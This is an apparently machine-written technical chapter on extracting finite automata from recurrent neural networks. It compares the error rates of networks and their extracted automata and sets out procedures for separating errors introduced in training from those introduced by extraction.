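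Allowing more time for extraction often makes little difference when the network has learned its language badly. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 40 poorly trained networks with time limits between 50 and 1,000 seconds, and fidelity rose only slightly with each increase. Equivalence checks took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run, L* spent at least 314 seconds on a single revision. L* was slow because it had to fill an ever larger table with the network's answers, so a faster version might get further.

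Stopping early can produce a more accurate automaton. If Weiss and colleagues had stopped extraction from the digit network after one minute, they would have obtained the correct seven-state automaton without discovering that the network accepts "aca11".

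## Can an extracted automaton be more accurate than its network?

An extracted automaton can be more accurate than its network, and researchers have reported cases since the earliest extraction experiments. In 1991, Giles and colleagues wrote that for most of their trained networks, the automaton classified unseen strings better than the network did. For example, on the randomly generated ten-state language from the fourth section, the trained networks usually misclassified fewer than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. The extracted automaton misclassified none, because it was identical to the one that generated the language.

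That automaton repaired all of the network's errors and introduced none. Its fidelity therefore equaled the network's accuracy, which was usually over 99%. Giles and colleagues were not surprised that the automaton was more accurate, since a network can accumulate small errors as it reads a long string.

But they were comparing the networks with the automaton they had picked as their best guess after trying several values of q.

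### Error rates for 125 networks

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They made five training sets of different sizes for a random ten-state language. Each set used the shortest strings, half of them in the language and half outside it. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden neurons on each set, adding strings until a network classified the whole set correctly.

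They then ran the grid method on every network with q from 2 to 10 and discarded any automaton that misclassified a training string. The table compares the average error of the networks with that of the smallest remaining automata.

| Training strings | Network, length 1–15 | Automaton, length 1–15 | Network, length 100 | Automaton, length 100 | Network, length 1,000 | Automaton, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
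| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.61% | 0.02% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.07% | 1.35% | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 26.23% | 12.00% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 48.50% | 38.52% | 47.47% | 37.38% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 61.17% | 42.91% | 60.24% | 41.70% |

With 1,000 training strings, the networks were wrong on 4.61% of the 100-symbol strings and the automata on 0.02%. The automata were therefore right on more than 99% of the strings that the networks got wrong.

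With 100 training strings, the smallest consistent automata were on average ten points more accurate than the networks on strings longer than 15 symbols. On strings of up to 15 symbols, they were wrong slightly more often than the networks, by a margin far too small to matter. These averages do not support the paper's conclusion that the smallest consistent automaton "always outperformed the trained network".

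The large gains in the last row are also less impressive than they seem. Networks trained on 50 strings were wrong more than half the time, so an automaton could easily be more accurate without having found the rule.

An extracted automaton can appear more accurate than its network for three reasons. Extraction can remove the network's drift, labeled strings can supply information that the network lacks, or the test set can favor a crude automaton.

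### How a loop removes drift

The one-neuron memory with w = 3 from the third section loses its bit at the fourth step. Suppose a network uses this neuron to recognize grammar 1, "only 1s". The neuron starts at 0.95, and a value above 0.5 means yes. Each 1 updates the neuron as before, and each 0 sets it to 0.05.

After one, two, three and four 1s, the neuron's value is 0.76, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.49. The network therefore wrongly rejects 1111 and every longer run of 1s. It makes no other errors, because after a 0 the value never exceeds about 0.33.

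Now extract an automaton with the grid method, using two intervals that meet at 0.5:

1. The starting value, 0.95, is in the upper cell, which becomes an accepting state.
2. A 1 moves the value to 0.76, which is still in the upper cell. The method has already visited this cell, so it draws a loop and explores no further 1s from there.
3. A 0 moves the value to 0.05, in the lower cell, which becomes a rejecting state.
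4. From 0.05, a 1 leads to 0.17 and a 0 leads back to 0.05. Both values are in the lower cell, so the method draws two more loops and stops.

The result is the correct two-state automaton for "only 1s". The search never reached the fourth 1, where the network fails. The loop in step 2 treats every later 1 like the first, which is correct for the language even though the network behaves differently.

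Grids with three to seven intervals also give the correct automaton. With eight intervals, the neuron's values 0.95, 0.76, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.49 fall into five different cells, and the method returns a five-state automaton that accepts only the empty string, 1, 11 and 111. This automaton classifies every string as the network does, including those the network gets wrong.

The results of Omlin and Giles fit this explanation. The coarsest grid that gave a consistent automaton always gave the smallest consistent one. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the other consistent automata were wrong on 0.18% of strings of up to 15 symbols, 2.00% of strings of 100 symbols and 4.41% of strings of 1,000 symbols. The last figure is close to the networks' own 4.59%, as one would expect if finer grids reproduce more of the drift. But those automata may also have made errors that the networks did not, and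 the error rates alone are not enough to distinguish these from errors caused by the drift.

Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors on long strings to an internal representation that becomes less stable as strings get longer. But the error rates hardly changed between strings of 100 symbols and strings of 1,000, so most of the drift was probably over by the hundredth symbol, much as the neuron settles near 0.33 and stays there.

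The loop repairs errors only because "only 1s" requires the network to remember something forever. For a language with a length limit, like the one in the fourth section, the same kind of loop introduces errors.

### A proof for the automaton but not for the network

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) give an example in which extraction makes drift impossible. They trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic by moving around a grid and reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training examples showed each move and each symbol read or written, but not the internal states of the program that produced them.

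In one version, the hidden state is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the controller. The controller updates this list using a separate table of transition probabilities for each input symbol. To extract a discrete controller, Papazov and colleagues keep only the most probable next state for each pair of current state and input symbol.

The rounding matters because even a tiny probability of a wrong transition can add up over many steps. Additional training reduced the second-largest probabilities to about one in ten million. If the correct state lost that fraction of its probability at every step and regained none, it would lose half of its probability after about 7 million steps, while adding two 5,000-digit numbers takes up to 50 million steps.

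Papazov and colleagues prove that the extracted controllers are correct for inputs of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers checked them. For the neural controllers, they also assume that the total leakage stays below a fixed limit, however long the computation runs. They support this assumption with tests but do not prove it.

They did not measure a gain in accuracy, because several neural controllers made no errors even on the 50-million-step additions. Either the leakage in those controllers was smaller than in this calculation, or some of the probability flowed back. Extraction therefore let them prove more about the controllers, but it may not have improved anything a test could detect.

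### Correct automata from networks that fail on long strings

Wang and colleagues tested how early in training a correct automaton can be extracted. For each Tomita grammar, they trained networks for seven different numbers of passes through the training data and extracted an automaton from each. They tested the networks and automata on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols. The table shows the shortest training time that gave a correct automaton, and every longer time also gave one.

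| Grammar | Passes needed for a correct automaton | Network's score then, short strings | Network's score then, 200 symbols | Network's score after the longest training, 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 210 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
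| 7 | 60 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(For grammars 1, 2, 6 and 7, the paper labels the two sets only "train" and "test". The values suggest that they are also short and long strings.)

On grammar 3, an automaton extracted after only ten passes was correct, even though the network scored 0.09 on the long strings. On grammar 4, the automaton was correct from 40 passes onward, although the network never scored above 0.01 on long strings. On grammar 5, however, no correct automaton appeared until the network was right.

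The difference probably comes from the networks' accuracy on short strings. Wang and colleagues took the hidden states for clustering from strings of at most 15 symbols. The networks for grammars 3 and 4 were almost always right on those strings, so the clusters contained nearly the right transitions, and the majority vote could discard a few bad ones. Errors that appear only after the fifteenth symbol could not affect the automaton.

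The early networks for grammar 5 were wrong on short strings too. Because the number of errors stayed nearly constant, Wang and colleagues think training was stuck at poor weights. They also think the hidden states had not yet begun to separate correctly. Extraction could not correct these errors, because they came from transitions the networks had not learned rather than from drift.

### What a score of 0.09 means

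A heading in the paper's table labels these scores as errors, while the text treats them as accuracies. They can't be errors, because a fully trained network scores 1.0. They don't make sense as accuracies either, because the early networks scored 0.0 on grammar 6. That would mean they got every string wrong, even though a network that rejects every string would be right about two-thirds of the time.

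The numbers do fit a third measure, the F1 score, which focuses on the strings that a model accepts:

F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + wrong acceptances + wrong rejections)

The incorrect automata for grammars 5 and 6 probably accepted every string, because their F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.5 are exactly what a model that accepts everything would get. Such a model has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of test strings in the language. That share is half for grammar 5 and about a third for grammar 6. A model that rejects everything would have an F1 of 0.

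If the scores are F1 scores, the network for grammar 3 may have classified far more than 9% of the strings correctly. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 long strings belonged to the language, and that the network accepted all of them and 2,000 others. Its F1 would be 200/2,200, or 0.09, but its accuracy would be 98%. (The incorrect automata for grammars 2 and 7 scored 0.002, which would fit about 100 strings in the language in each of those test sets.) The correct automaton would still be more accurate than the network, but by two percentage points instead of 91.

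The choice of score can even make an incorrect automaton appear more accurate than its network. On grammar 5, all the incorrect automata scored 0.67, while the networks they came from scored between 0.30 and 0.63 on the same long strings. If these are F1 scores, an automaton could outscore those networks by accepting every string.

### When almost every test string should be rejected

An automaton can also be more accurate than its network on long strings even if it makes errors itself. The two nine-neuron networks from the fourth section made no errors on strings of up to 15 symbols, while their automata scored 93% and 98%. Wang and colleagues then tested all four on strings of 20 to 200 symbols. As the strings got longer, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer, until the automata were more accurate.

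Wang and colleagues explain this by the changing mix of strings. A longer random string is more likely to break the rule somewhere, so a larger share of the test strings should be rejected. The automata had learned languages similar to the correct ones, and they rejected most of these strings. They suggest that the networks treated these strings as noise and accepted more and more of them by mistake.

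The effect on the automata is easy to calculate for "no 000". The table compares two clearly wrong automata, one that rejects every string and one that rejects every string containing 00.

| String length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strings in the language | 75% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Accuracy if the automaton rejects everything | 25% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
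| Accuracy if the automaton rejects any 00 | 65.6% | 64.8% | 80.4% | 98.3% | 99.97% |

Only about six in 100 million random strings of 200 symbols belong to the language. A single-state automaton that rejects every string would therefore be more accurate than any network that made a few errors in a sample of 100,000 such strings. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, the same automaton would score 50% at every length.

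The rest of the explanation, about noise, is less convincing. Drift would also produce wrong acceptances, because a network must retain the information that 000 has occurred until the string ends, and it is more likely to lose that information over a longer string. The automata's rejecting states cannot drift. The automata therefore probably did correct some errors caused by drift, but a test set that consists almost entirely of rejected strings doesn't measure how much of the rule they had captured.

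The mix of strings cannot explain every gain on long strings. The automata for grammar 3 in the training-time experiment had a perfect score, so they must have accepted the few strings that belong to the language as well as rejecting the rest.

### Large automata from partly trained networks

Dave and colleagues stopped training the partly trained networks in the third section at 85% to 90% accuracy. From these networks, L* extracted automata with more than 100 states for grammars 5 and 6, while clustering gave close to the correct number of states, which is four for grammar 5 and three for grammar 6.

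According to the abstract, the large automata came from these partly trained networks. But in its discussion of ordinary training, the paper also reports L* automata with more than 200 states for grammar 5, so stopping training early is not the only way to get an oversized automaton.

These automata are probably large because the networks were bad, not because extraction failed. Weiss and colleagues guarantee that L* never returns an automaton more complicated than the network's language requires. If L* returns 100 states, no automaton with fewer can agree with the network on every string. The four-state automaton from clustering must therefore disagree with the network on at least one string.

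A large automaton can still give answers that differ from the network's, as the 134-state automaton for email addresses did. The number of states shows that the network is complicated, but only measuring fidelity can show whether the automaton has captured the network's behavior. For grammars 3 and 7, L* failed to extract a valid automaton from the partly trained LSTMs and GRUs.

The clustered automata are small partly because an automaton built from K clusters can have at most K states, however complicated the network is. But clustering does not always give small automata. Mali and colleagues also used it to extract the very large automata from their early-stopped networks.

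If a clustered automaton for grammar 5 is exactly right and its network is right on 87% of strings, the automaton agrees with the network on only 87% of strings. This low fidelity makes it a poor description of the network, though it would be a good replacement. An L* automaton with perfect fidelity would reproduce the network's errors, so it would be right on only 87% of strings. Dave and colleagues correctly call clustering more stable, but part of that stability comes from leaving out some of the network's behavior.

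### Labels that correct the automaton

Clustering had another advantage in this comparison. Dave and colleagues used it to extract five automata from each network, with more clusters each time, and kept the one that scored best on labeled validation strings. With L*, they extracted only one automaton per network and made no such selection.

Those labels contained information the network did not have. The validation set for each grammar had 2,000 strings, and a network that is 85% to 90% accurate gets 200 to 300 of them wrong. On these strings, an automaton scores higher against the labels if it corrects the network's errors than if it reproduces them.

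Even a few attempts can make a large difference. Suppose each of the five automata independently has a one-in-three chance of being correct. The chance that at least one is correct is then 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%, and a good validation set will usually identify it. Without labels, picking one of the five at random would succeed only a third of the time. The real advantage was probably smaller, because the attempts in the experiment shared a network and so were not independent.

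Labeled strings do not always help an automaton in this way. Omlin and Giles discarded automata that misclassified training strings, but their networks had learned to classify all those strings correctly, so using the networks' outputs instead of the labels would have discarded the same automata. The labels therefore cannot explain the drop from 4.61% to 0.02%, and the most likely explanation is the removal of drift.

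Labels can also enter the automaton directly. Ginn and colleagues built their transducer's arrows by running the network on the training words and on many artificial ones. They used the network's predicted outputs for the artificial words, but the correct outputs from the data for the training words. The correct output for a training word could therefore reach the transducer even if the network got that word wrong, which is an exception to their statement that any error in the network carries over into the transducer.

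They also used labeled words outside the training set to choose the settings for training and extraction. One setting was how often a conflicting transition had to occur before the method split a state instead of dropping the rarer transition. A higher threshold can remove occasional network errors, but it can also remove real exceptions in the language. The labeled words help show which effect matters more.

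The correct outputs covered only the training words. For the other words, the transducer still depended on the network's predictions, including any that were wrong. When Ginn and colleagues left out the artificial words, accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points on the word-inflection and pronunciation data they tested.

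## How can one test whether training or extraction is at fault?

A wrong answer from an extracted automaton can come from the network or from the extraction, and the automaton's accuracy does not distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the experimenter runs the network N and the automaton A on the same strings, checks their answers against the target language L, and counts the inherited, introduced and repaired errors.

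### The procedure

1. Fix the target. Write L as a DFA or a short program that can label any string. For Tomita grammar 3, this means deciding which of the two published versions the training data followed.
2. Fix the test distribution, meaning how long the strings are and how many of them belong to L. If random strings almost never belong to L, draw accepted and rejected strings separately.
3. Draw new strings. Nobody should have used them to train the network, to decide when to stop training, to build the automaton, or to choose among several automata.
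4. Run L, N and A on every string and record all three answers.
5. Count the inherited, introduced and repaired errors.
6. Repeat the count for each range of string lengths.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Marzouk points out that a standard state-merging algorithm can match any finite set of strings perfectly, so an automaton's score on the strings used to build it is weak evidence.

### Ten thousand strings

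Suppose the three answers on 10,000 strings come out like this:

| | A is right | A is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N is right** | 9,450 | 150 | 9,600 |
| **N is wrong** | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| **Total** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The automaton is wrong on 500 strings. Of these errors, 350, or 70%, come from the network, and extraction introduced the other 150. The automaton and the network disagree on 150 + 50 = 200 strings, so fidelity is 98%.

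Somebody who saw only the two accuracies, 96% and 95%, would probably conclude that extraction cost one percentage point and therefore caused 100 of the 500 errors. It caused 150, but it also repaired 50 of the network's errors, which hides a third of the damage. The same two accuracies are compatible with very different counts:

| Inherited | Repaired | Introduced | Fidelity | Inherited share of A's errors |
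|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 100 | 99% | 80% |
| 350 | 50 | 150 | 98% | 70% |
| 200 | 200 | 300 | 95% | 40% |
| 0 | 400 | 500 | 91% | 0% |

In the last row, the automaton makes none of the network's errors, and all 500 of its own come from extraction.

The 70% estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points at 95% confidence. A test on 500 strings would have produced only about 25 automaton errors and a margin of about 18 points, too wide to be of much use.

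Splitting the strings by length can change the diagnosis. Suppose the same 10,000 strings divide as follows, with 2,500 in each range:

| Length | N wrong | Inherited | Repaired | Introduced | A wrong | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| 21–50 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 35 | 125 | 72% |
| 51–100 | 290 | 250 | 40 | 35 | 285 | 88% |

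Training and extraction are both at fault here. Extraction introduces errors at about the same rate at every length, while the network's own errors start after ten symbols and then increase, as they would with drift. Someone who tested only strings of up to 20 symbols would have attributed 80 of the automaton's 90 errors to extraction.

Both models can also get the same string wrong by coincidence. If the automaton's errors had fallen at random, about 20 of them would have coincided with the network's 400, so 350 shared errors are far too many to be chance. But an automaton that rejects everything will wrongly reject every string that its network wrongly rejects, without having copied anything from it. This can't be detected from the count alone, which is one reason for the controls described below.

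### The same count on published figures

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, report the network's accuracy, the automaton's accuracy and the fidelity for 20 networks, along with the size of each test set. That is enough to recover the number of strings in each group. Here are two LSTMs that had learned their grammars badly, with automata extracted by L*:

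| | Test strings | N wrong | A wrong | Disagreements | Inherited | Repaired | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar 5 | 577 | 147 | 147 | 14 | 140 | 7 | 7 |
| Grammar 6 | 947 | 341 | 339 | 94 | 293 | 48 | 46 |

Training is mainly at fault on both grammars, since the automaton inherits 95% of its errors on grammar 5 and 86% on grammar 6 from the network. On grammar 6, the two models disagree on one string in ten even though their accuracies are almost equal, at 63.99% and 64.20%, so similar accuracies don't show that the extraction was near-perfect.

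The calculation can also expose a mistake in the figures. For the grammar 2 LSTM, the percentages correspond to one network error and one disagreement in 160 strings, so the automaton can be wrong on at most two strings. Its published accuracy corresponds to three errors, so at least one of the figures must be incorrect or come from other strings. Slimi and colleagues also print a formula for fidelity that adds up the disagreements, so perfect agreement would score 0, but their results give it as 100. Publishing the four counts would avoid both problems.

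### What zero disagreements establish

Suppose that N and A agree on all 3,000 random strings in a test. If they really disagreed on a share p of all such strings, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the disagreement rate were above 0.1%, a test of 3,000 random strings would find at least one disagreement about 95% of the time or more. In general, if n random strings produce no disagreement, the rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

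This limit applies only to strings drawn in the same way. Only one string of 20 symbols is in the language of grammar 1, and the chance that 3,000 random strings of that length include it is about 0.3%. An automaton that rejects everything would therefore almost certainly pass the test against a perfect network. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat random testing as the obvious way to check a network, but report that other methods found errors faster.

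The limit also assumes that the test strings are new. Weiss and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gorman and Sproat trained a network to write out numbers as a finite-state transducer would. The network made no errors on 2.2 million development examples. If those had been fresh random examples, the error rate would have been below about 1.4 per million, so a further test on 240,000 examples should have shown less than one error on average. The network did make errors on that test, at a rate below one in 10,000. Perhaps Gorman and Sproat had used the development examples to decide when to stop training, or the final test contained a different mix of numbers.

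Searching near strings that a network classifies correctly can find errors that random sampling misses. Wang and colleagues collected 200-symbol strings that both a trained network and the correct DFA accepted. For each string, they searched for a single insertion, deletion or replacement that kept it in the language but made the network reject it. They found such a change for 96% of the strings with a plain recurrent network trained on grammar 3, but found none with two other kinds of network. Each string has several hundred one-edit neighbors, so the plain network may still have classified most of them correctly. One can use the same method to look for disagreements between a network and its extracted automaton by replacing the correct DFA with the automaton.

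### Letting the target decide about a single string

If L is regular, the experimenter can compare A with an automaton for L without using random strings. The experimenter runs the two automata side by side, starting from the pair of start states and following every symbol from each new pair. The search ends because there are only finitely many pairs. If one state in a pair accepts and the other rejects, A is wrong on the string that leads to that pair, and exploring short paths first finds a shortest such string. If no such pair exists, A is correct on every string.

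*Tensorized Automata* (2026), a paper on learned representations of automata, keeps this exact check separate from a test on all strings of up to six symbols, and notes that agreement on those short strings alone does not establish equivalence. Two DFAs with m and n states that accept different languages differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols, so agreement up to six symbols guarantees equivalence only if the two DFAs have at most eight states in total.

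When the comparison finds a string that the automaton A gets wrong, running the network N on that string shows where the error came from. For example, if L is "no 000" and the language of A is "does not end in 000", A wrongly accepts 0001. If N also accepts 0001, A inherited the error from N, and if N rejects it, extraction introduced the error.

Such a ruling is certain for that one string but doesn't show how common the fault is. It also matters how the string was found, because different searches find different kinds of error. Strings on which A and L differ are inherited or introduced errors. The counterexamples in an L* run are strings on which A and N differ, so for the automaton proposed at that point they are introduced or repaired errors, never inherited ones. When Weiss and colleagues sorted their counterexamples by whether the network or the automaton was wrong, they proved that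 some networks had faults, but they could not measure what share of the final automaton's errors came from the network.

### A network with hand-set weights

The most direct way to test an extractor is to give it a network that is known to be right. Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how to build one from any DFA without training. They use a second-order network, with one neuron for each state and one more for the answer. The neuron for the current state should be close to 1 and the other state neurons close to 0. A single number H sets the strength of the connections:

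- For every arrow from state j to state i on some symbol, neuron j feeds neuron i with weight +H when the network reads that symbol.
- If the arrow leads away from state j, neuron j also feeds itself with weight −H, which switches it off.
- Neuron j feeds the answer neuron with weight +H if the arrow leads to an accepting state, and −H if it leads to a rejecting one.
- Every neuron has a constant input of −H/2, and all other weights are 0.

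Each neuron sums its inputs and applies the sigmoid function. When the network for the four-state "no 000" automaton, with H = 20, is in q0 and reads a 0, the neuron for q1 receives 20 − 10 = 10 and moves to sigmoid(10), or 0.99995. The neuron for q0 receives −20 − 10 = −30 and drops to nearly 0. The neurons for q2 and q3 receive only the constant −10, so they stay near 0.00005.

These values cannot drift. Suppose that at some step the neuron for the current state is at least 0.999 and the other state neurons are at most 0.001. In this automaton, no more than three arrows with the same symbol lead to the same state. The other state neurons can therefore add at most 20 × 0.003 = 0.06 to the input of a neuron that should be off, so that input stays below −9.9. The neuron that should switch on receives at least 20 × 0.999 − 20 × 0.001 − 10 = 9.96. After the update, every state neuron is within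 0.0001 of its ideal value, so the same argument applies to every later step. The answer neuron is on the right side of 0.5 for the same reason. The network therefore gives the same answer as the automaton on strings of any length.

Larger automata can produce more stray signals and need a larger H. Omlin and Giles built a random 100-state DFA into a network and tested it on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols. The network made no errors once H was above 6.3. Their formula is slightly too generous in guaranteeing perfect behavior at H = 10.4. The derivation allows a sigmoid's input to reach 0.5 where its output must be at most 0.5, which requires an input of at most 0. It also assumes that a neuron that is off settles where it would without stray signals. An experimenter should choose a larger H and check it directly, as above.

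When an extractor runs on such a network, N and L are the same language, so every error in the automaton is an introduced error. A failure therefore proves that extraction can go wrong even when the network is correct. A success is weaker evidence, because hidden states are more orderly in a hand-set network than in a trained one. Omlin and Giles do not claim that training would find these weights, but they do extend the analysis to networks in which every remaining connection has a small random weight. Extraction from those networks would be a somewhat harder test.

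Lowering H gives a control for the opposite fault. With H at 4 or below, a neuron that feeds back to itself has a single resting value, 0.5, and loses its state much as the one-neuron memory did in the third section. The 100-state network made many errors with H at 5 and almost none with H at 6. An experimenter could therefore set H low enough that the network fails on long strings, then check that the procedure attributes those errors to the network.

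### Changing the extractor

Running several extractors on one trained network keeps the effects of training fixed. If two extractors return automata that accept different languages, the automata cannot both be faithful to the network, so at least one extraction is at fault.

Dong and colleagues did this with three extraction methods. One of their LSTMs correctly classified all 995 test strings of balanced and unbalanced parentheses. L* produced an automaton that agreed with the network on 99.7% of them, while clustering with a majority vote produced one that agreed on only about 52%. The network made no errors on these strings, so extraction caused all the errors in both automata. The L* result also shows that a finite automaton could match the network almost perfectly on this test, so the low score was due to the clustering method as they ran it.

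Their own method, which extracts an automaton with probabilities on its arrows, reached 86% on the same network. But this automaton reads the sequence of clusters that the network's hidden states pass through, rather than the string itself, so the network has to process each string first. The other two automata don't have this advantage, and the comparison should account for it.

If several extractors return the same wrong automaton, the network is probably at fault, although the extractors may share a weakness, such as using only strings of up to 15 symbols. Even if every extractor fails, that doesn't prove the network is wrong. L* and clustering both failed on the email network, even on its training strings, all of which the network classified correctly.

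Changing one setting of a single extractor is a similar test. Wang and colleagues measured the automaton's accuracy, its fidelity to the network, and the share of extractions that gave a perfect automaton. Fidelity is always 100% when both the network and the automaton are perfect, so they made the fidelity test harder by flipping the labels of four training strings. They then trained five kinds of network on grammars 3, 4 and 7 and used 20 clusters to extract an automaton from each.

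Fidelity was 98% or higher in 11 of the 15 cases. It was lowest for an MI-RNN, a network that multiplies the contributions of the input and the hidden state instead of adding them. On grammar 7, this network was 99% accurate on clean data, but its automaton agreed with it on only 40% of the strings. Since the network was wrong on only about 1% of strings, the automaton must have been wrong on roughly 60%, and extraction must have introduced nearly all of those errors.

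Wang and colleagues attribute the low fidelity to the MI-RNN's sensitivity to the wrong labels. The count does not support this as a direct cause, since the wrong labels had hardly harmed the network itself. Fidelity rose when they increased the number of clusters from 6 to 30 on the same network, so the grouping was at least partly to blame. The wrong labels may still have had an indirect effect by making the hidden states harder to group. Testing that would require the fidelity for an MI-RNN trained on correct labels, with the same number of clusters and more than the single trial they report.

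### Changing the training run

One test is to train several networks from different random starting weights and apply the same extractor, with the same settings, to each. If the automaton's errors change with the network's errors from run to run, they come from training. If every network is right and every automaton is wrong in the same way, extraction is the likely cause. An error that every network makes and every automaton reproduces suggests a fault in the training strings, which may fit the wrong rule as well as the right one.

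Mali and colleagues applied one clustering method to ten networks of each kind and obtained stable automata from 8 second-order networks, 6 LSTMs and 5 plain recurrent networks. Even the largest gap, 8 versus 5, would arise by chance about one time in three if the kind of network made no difference. Almost all the networks had close to 100% validation accuracy, so under the count, most failures on such strings would be extraction errors. But training can make a network easier to extract from without changing its validation accuracy, as the third section described, and this control cannot separate that effect from a weakness of the extractor.

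A comparison between networks is easy to misread if it leaves out the networks' own errors. Wang and colleagues ran the same extraction on five kinds of network and found that the automata were generally less accurate on the harder grammars. On grammars 5 and 6, only second-order networks and MI-RNNs ever gave a correct automaton. They take this as a sign that harder grammars are harder for recurrent networks to learn. But they also describe all of the networks as well trained on short strings. If that holds for grammars 5 and 6, the networks had learned the rule on those strings and the errors came from extraction.

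### Experiments that leave out one kind of error

Some experiments are designed to rule out one of the two faults. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, test a system called MIPS, which turns a trained recurrent network into a short Python program. It groups the hidden states, looks for a pattern of whole numbers or bits in the positions of the groups, and searches for formulas that reproduce the network's updates. They kept only tasks that a network had learned with 100% test accuracy, because they wanted to study extraction rather than learning.

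MIPS solved 32 of the 62 remaining tasks, which means that it produced a program with no errors. By design, the other 30 failures belong to extraction, at least on inputs like those in the test. Michaud and colleagues found two main causes:

- The hidden states were close to a finite set, but noise or non-linear behavior put a few wrong numbers into the table of updates, and no simple formula fitted the result.
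- The network stored information in a continuous quantity, so there was no small set of states to find. This happened in tasks that ask which number has occurred most often so far.

The system's grouping step assumes that the network works like a finite-state machine. In the second case that assumption fails, even though the network gives the right answers.

A perfect score on one test batch is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Michaud and colleagues trained many networks in search of a small one that reached 100%, and they accepted that score on any test batch, so a network with a few rare errors could have passed by luck. Without this selection, zero errors on a batch of 65,536 fresh samples would put the error rate below about 1 in 22,000. For the addition of two ten-bit numbers, one batch covers at most 6% of the possible inputs. Michaud and colleagues later used a verification tool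 to prove that the extracted addition program is correct for binary numbers of any length, which is a stronger result than any test of the network could give.

MIPS's 52% success rate applies only to perfectly trained networks, so we can't use it to predict how well the method would work on a network that makes errors.

In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) tested extraction separately from training. They generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, which return a number instead of a yes or no. They trained an LSTM to imitate each one on 9,000 strings, extracted a new weighted automaton from the LSTM, and compared the two on strings not used in training. Because the score did not involve the original automaton, a badly trained network could not directly lower it.

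For numerical answers, the average squared errors obey a rule much like the identity for yes-or-no answers:

mean (A − L)² = mean (A − N)² + mean (N − L)² + 2 × mean (A − N)(N − L)

The last term is negative if extraction tends to move the network's outputs back towards the target, and positive if it tends to move them further away. In their main results, Okudono and colleagues report only the first term on the right. With outputs between 0 and 1, one version of their method had an average squared error of 0.00044, or a typical difference of about 0.02 between automaton and network.

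They had generated the targets themselves, so they could also have calculated the other two terms. Those terms would help explain why the extracted automata were too large. In one group, the targets had 20 states and the extracted automata averaged 38. The network may have learned something more complicated than the target, or the extractor may have added states to fit small fluctuations in the network's answers.

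Okudono and colleagues also trained networks on strings in which each symbol could appear in only one unbroken block, so that "aabccc" was allowed and "aaba" was not. On these networks, a version of the method that searched less widely for counterexamples gave the most faithful automata. They suggest that the wider search wasted effort on forbidden strings, where training had never determined the network's answers. This is a reason to choose the test distribution before deciding whether training or extraction is at fault, since the network may differ from the original automaton on forbidden strings and nothing in the training data could have corrected it.

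### When no target is known

Outside artificial languages, there is often no DFA for L. If people can judge individual strings, they can still count the errors without labeling every string. In the example with 10,000 strings, N and A disagree on only 200. Labeling those 200 reveals the 150 introduced and 50 repaired errors, which give the exact difference between the two accuracies on the test set. The inherited errors are among the 9,800 strings on which the models agree, and labeling a random sample of these gives an estimate of how many there are.

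Dong and colleagues also tested networks on film reviews, which have labels but no target automaton. L* ran out of time because the alphabet had about 21,000 words. For one LSTM and their probabilistic automaton, the published percentages correspond to 427 inherited, 54 repaired and 85 introduced errors on 2,134 reviews, so about 83% of the automaton's errors were inherited. Some of these may be reviews with a wrong or debatable label, which the count would still attribute to the network.

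Sometimes the experimenter knows only a rule that every accepted string must obey. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use such a rule to check networks. In their example, a network should recognize valid XML documents, which do not form a regular language. A DFA can still check that every opening tag is eventually followed by a matching closing tag, if the set of tags is fixed. The method then works like this:

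1. L* proposes an automaton for the network.
2. An exact comparison looks for a string that the proposed automaton accepts and the rule forbids.
3. If there is one, the network processes it. If the network accepts it too, the network is wrong. If not, the proposal is wrong, and L* uses the string to correct it.
4. If there is no such string, random strings test whether the network accepts anything that the proposal rejects. Any such string goes back to L* as a counterexample.

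For the email network, the rule "contains an @ sign" would have been enough to show that accepting "25.net" was the network's error. The method can't detect wrongly accepted strings that obey the rule, or strings that the network wrongly rejects. To look for wrong rejections, the experimenter needs a second rule that describes strings the network should accept.

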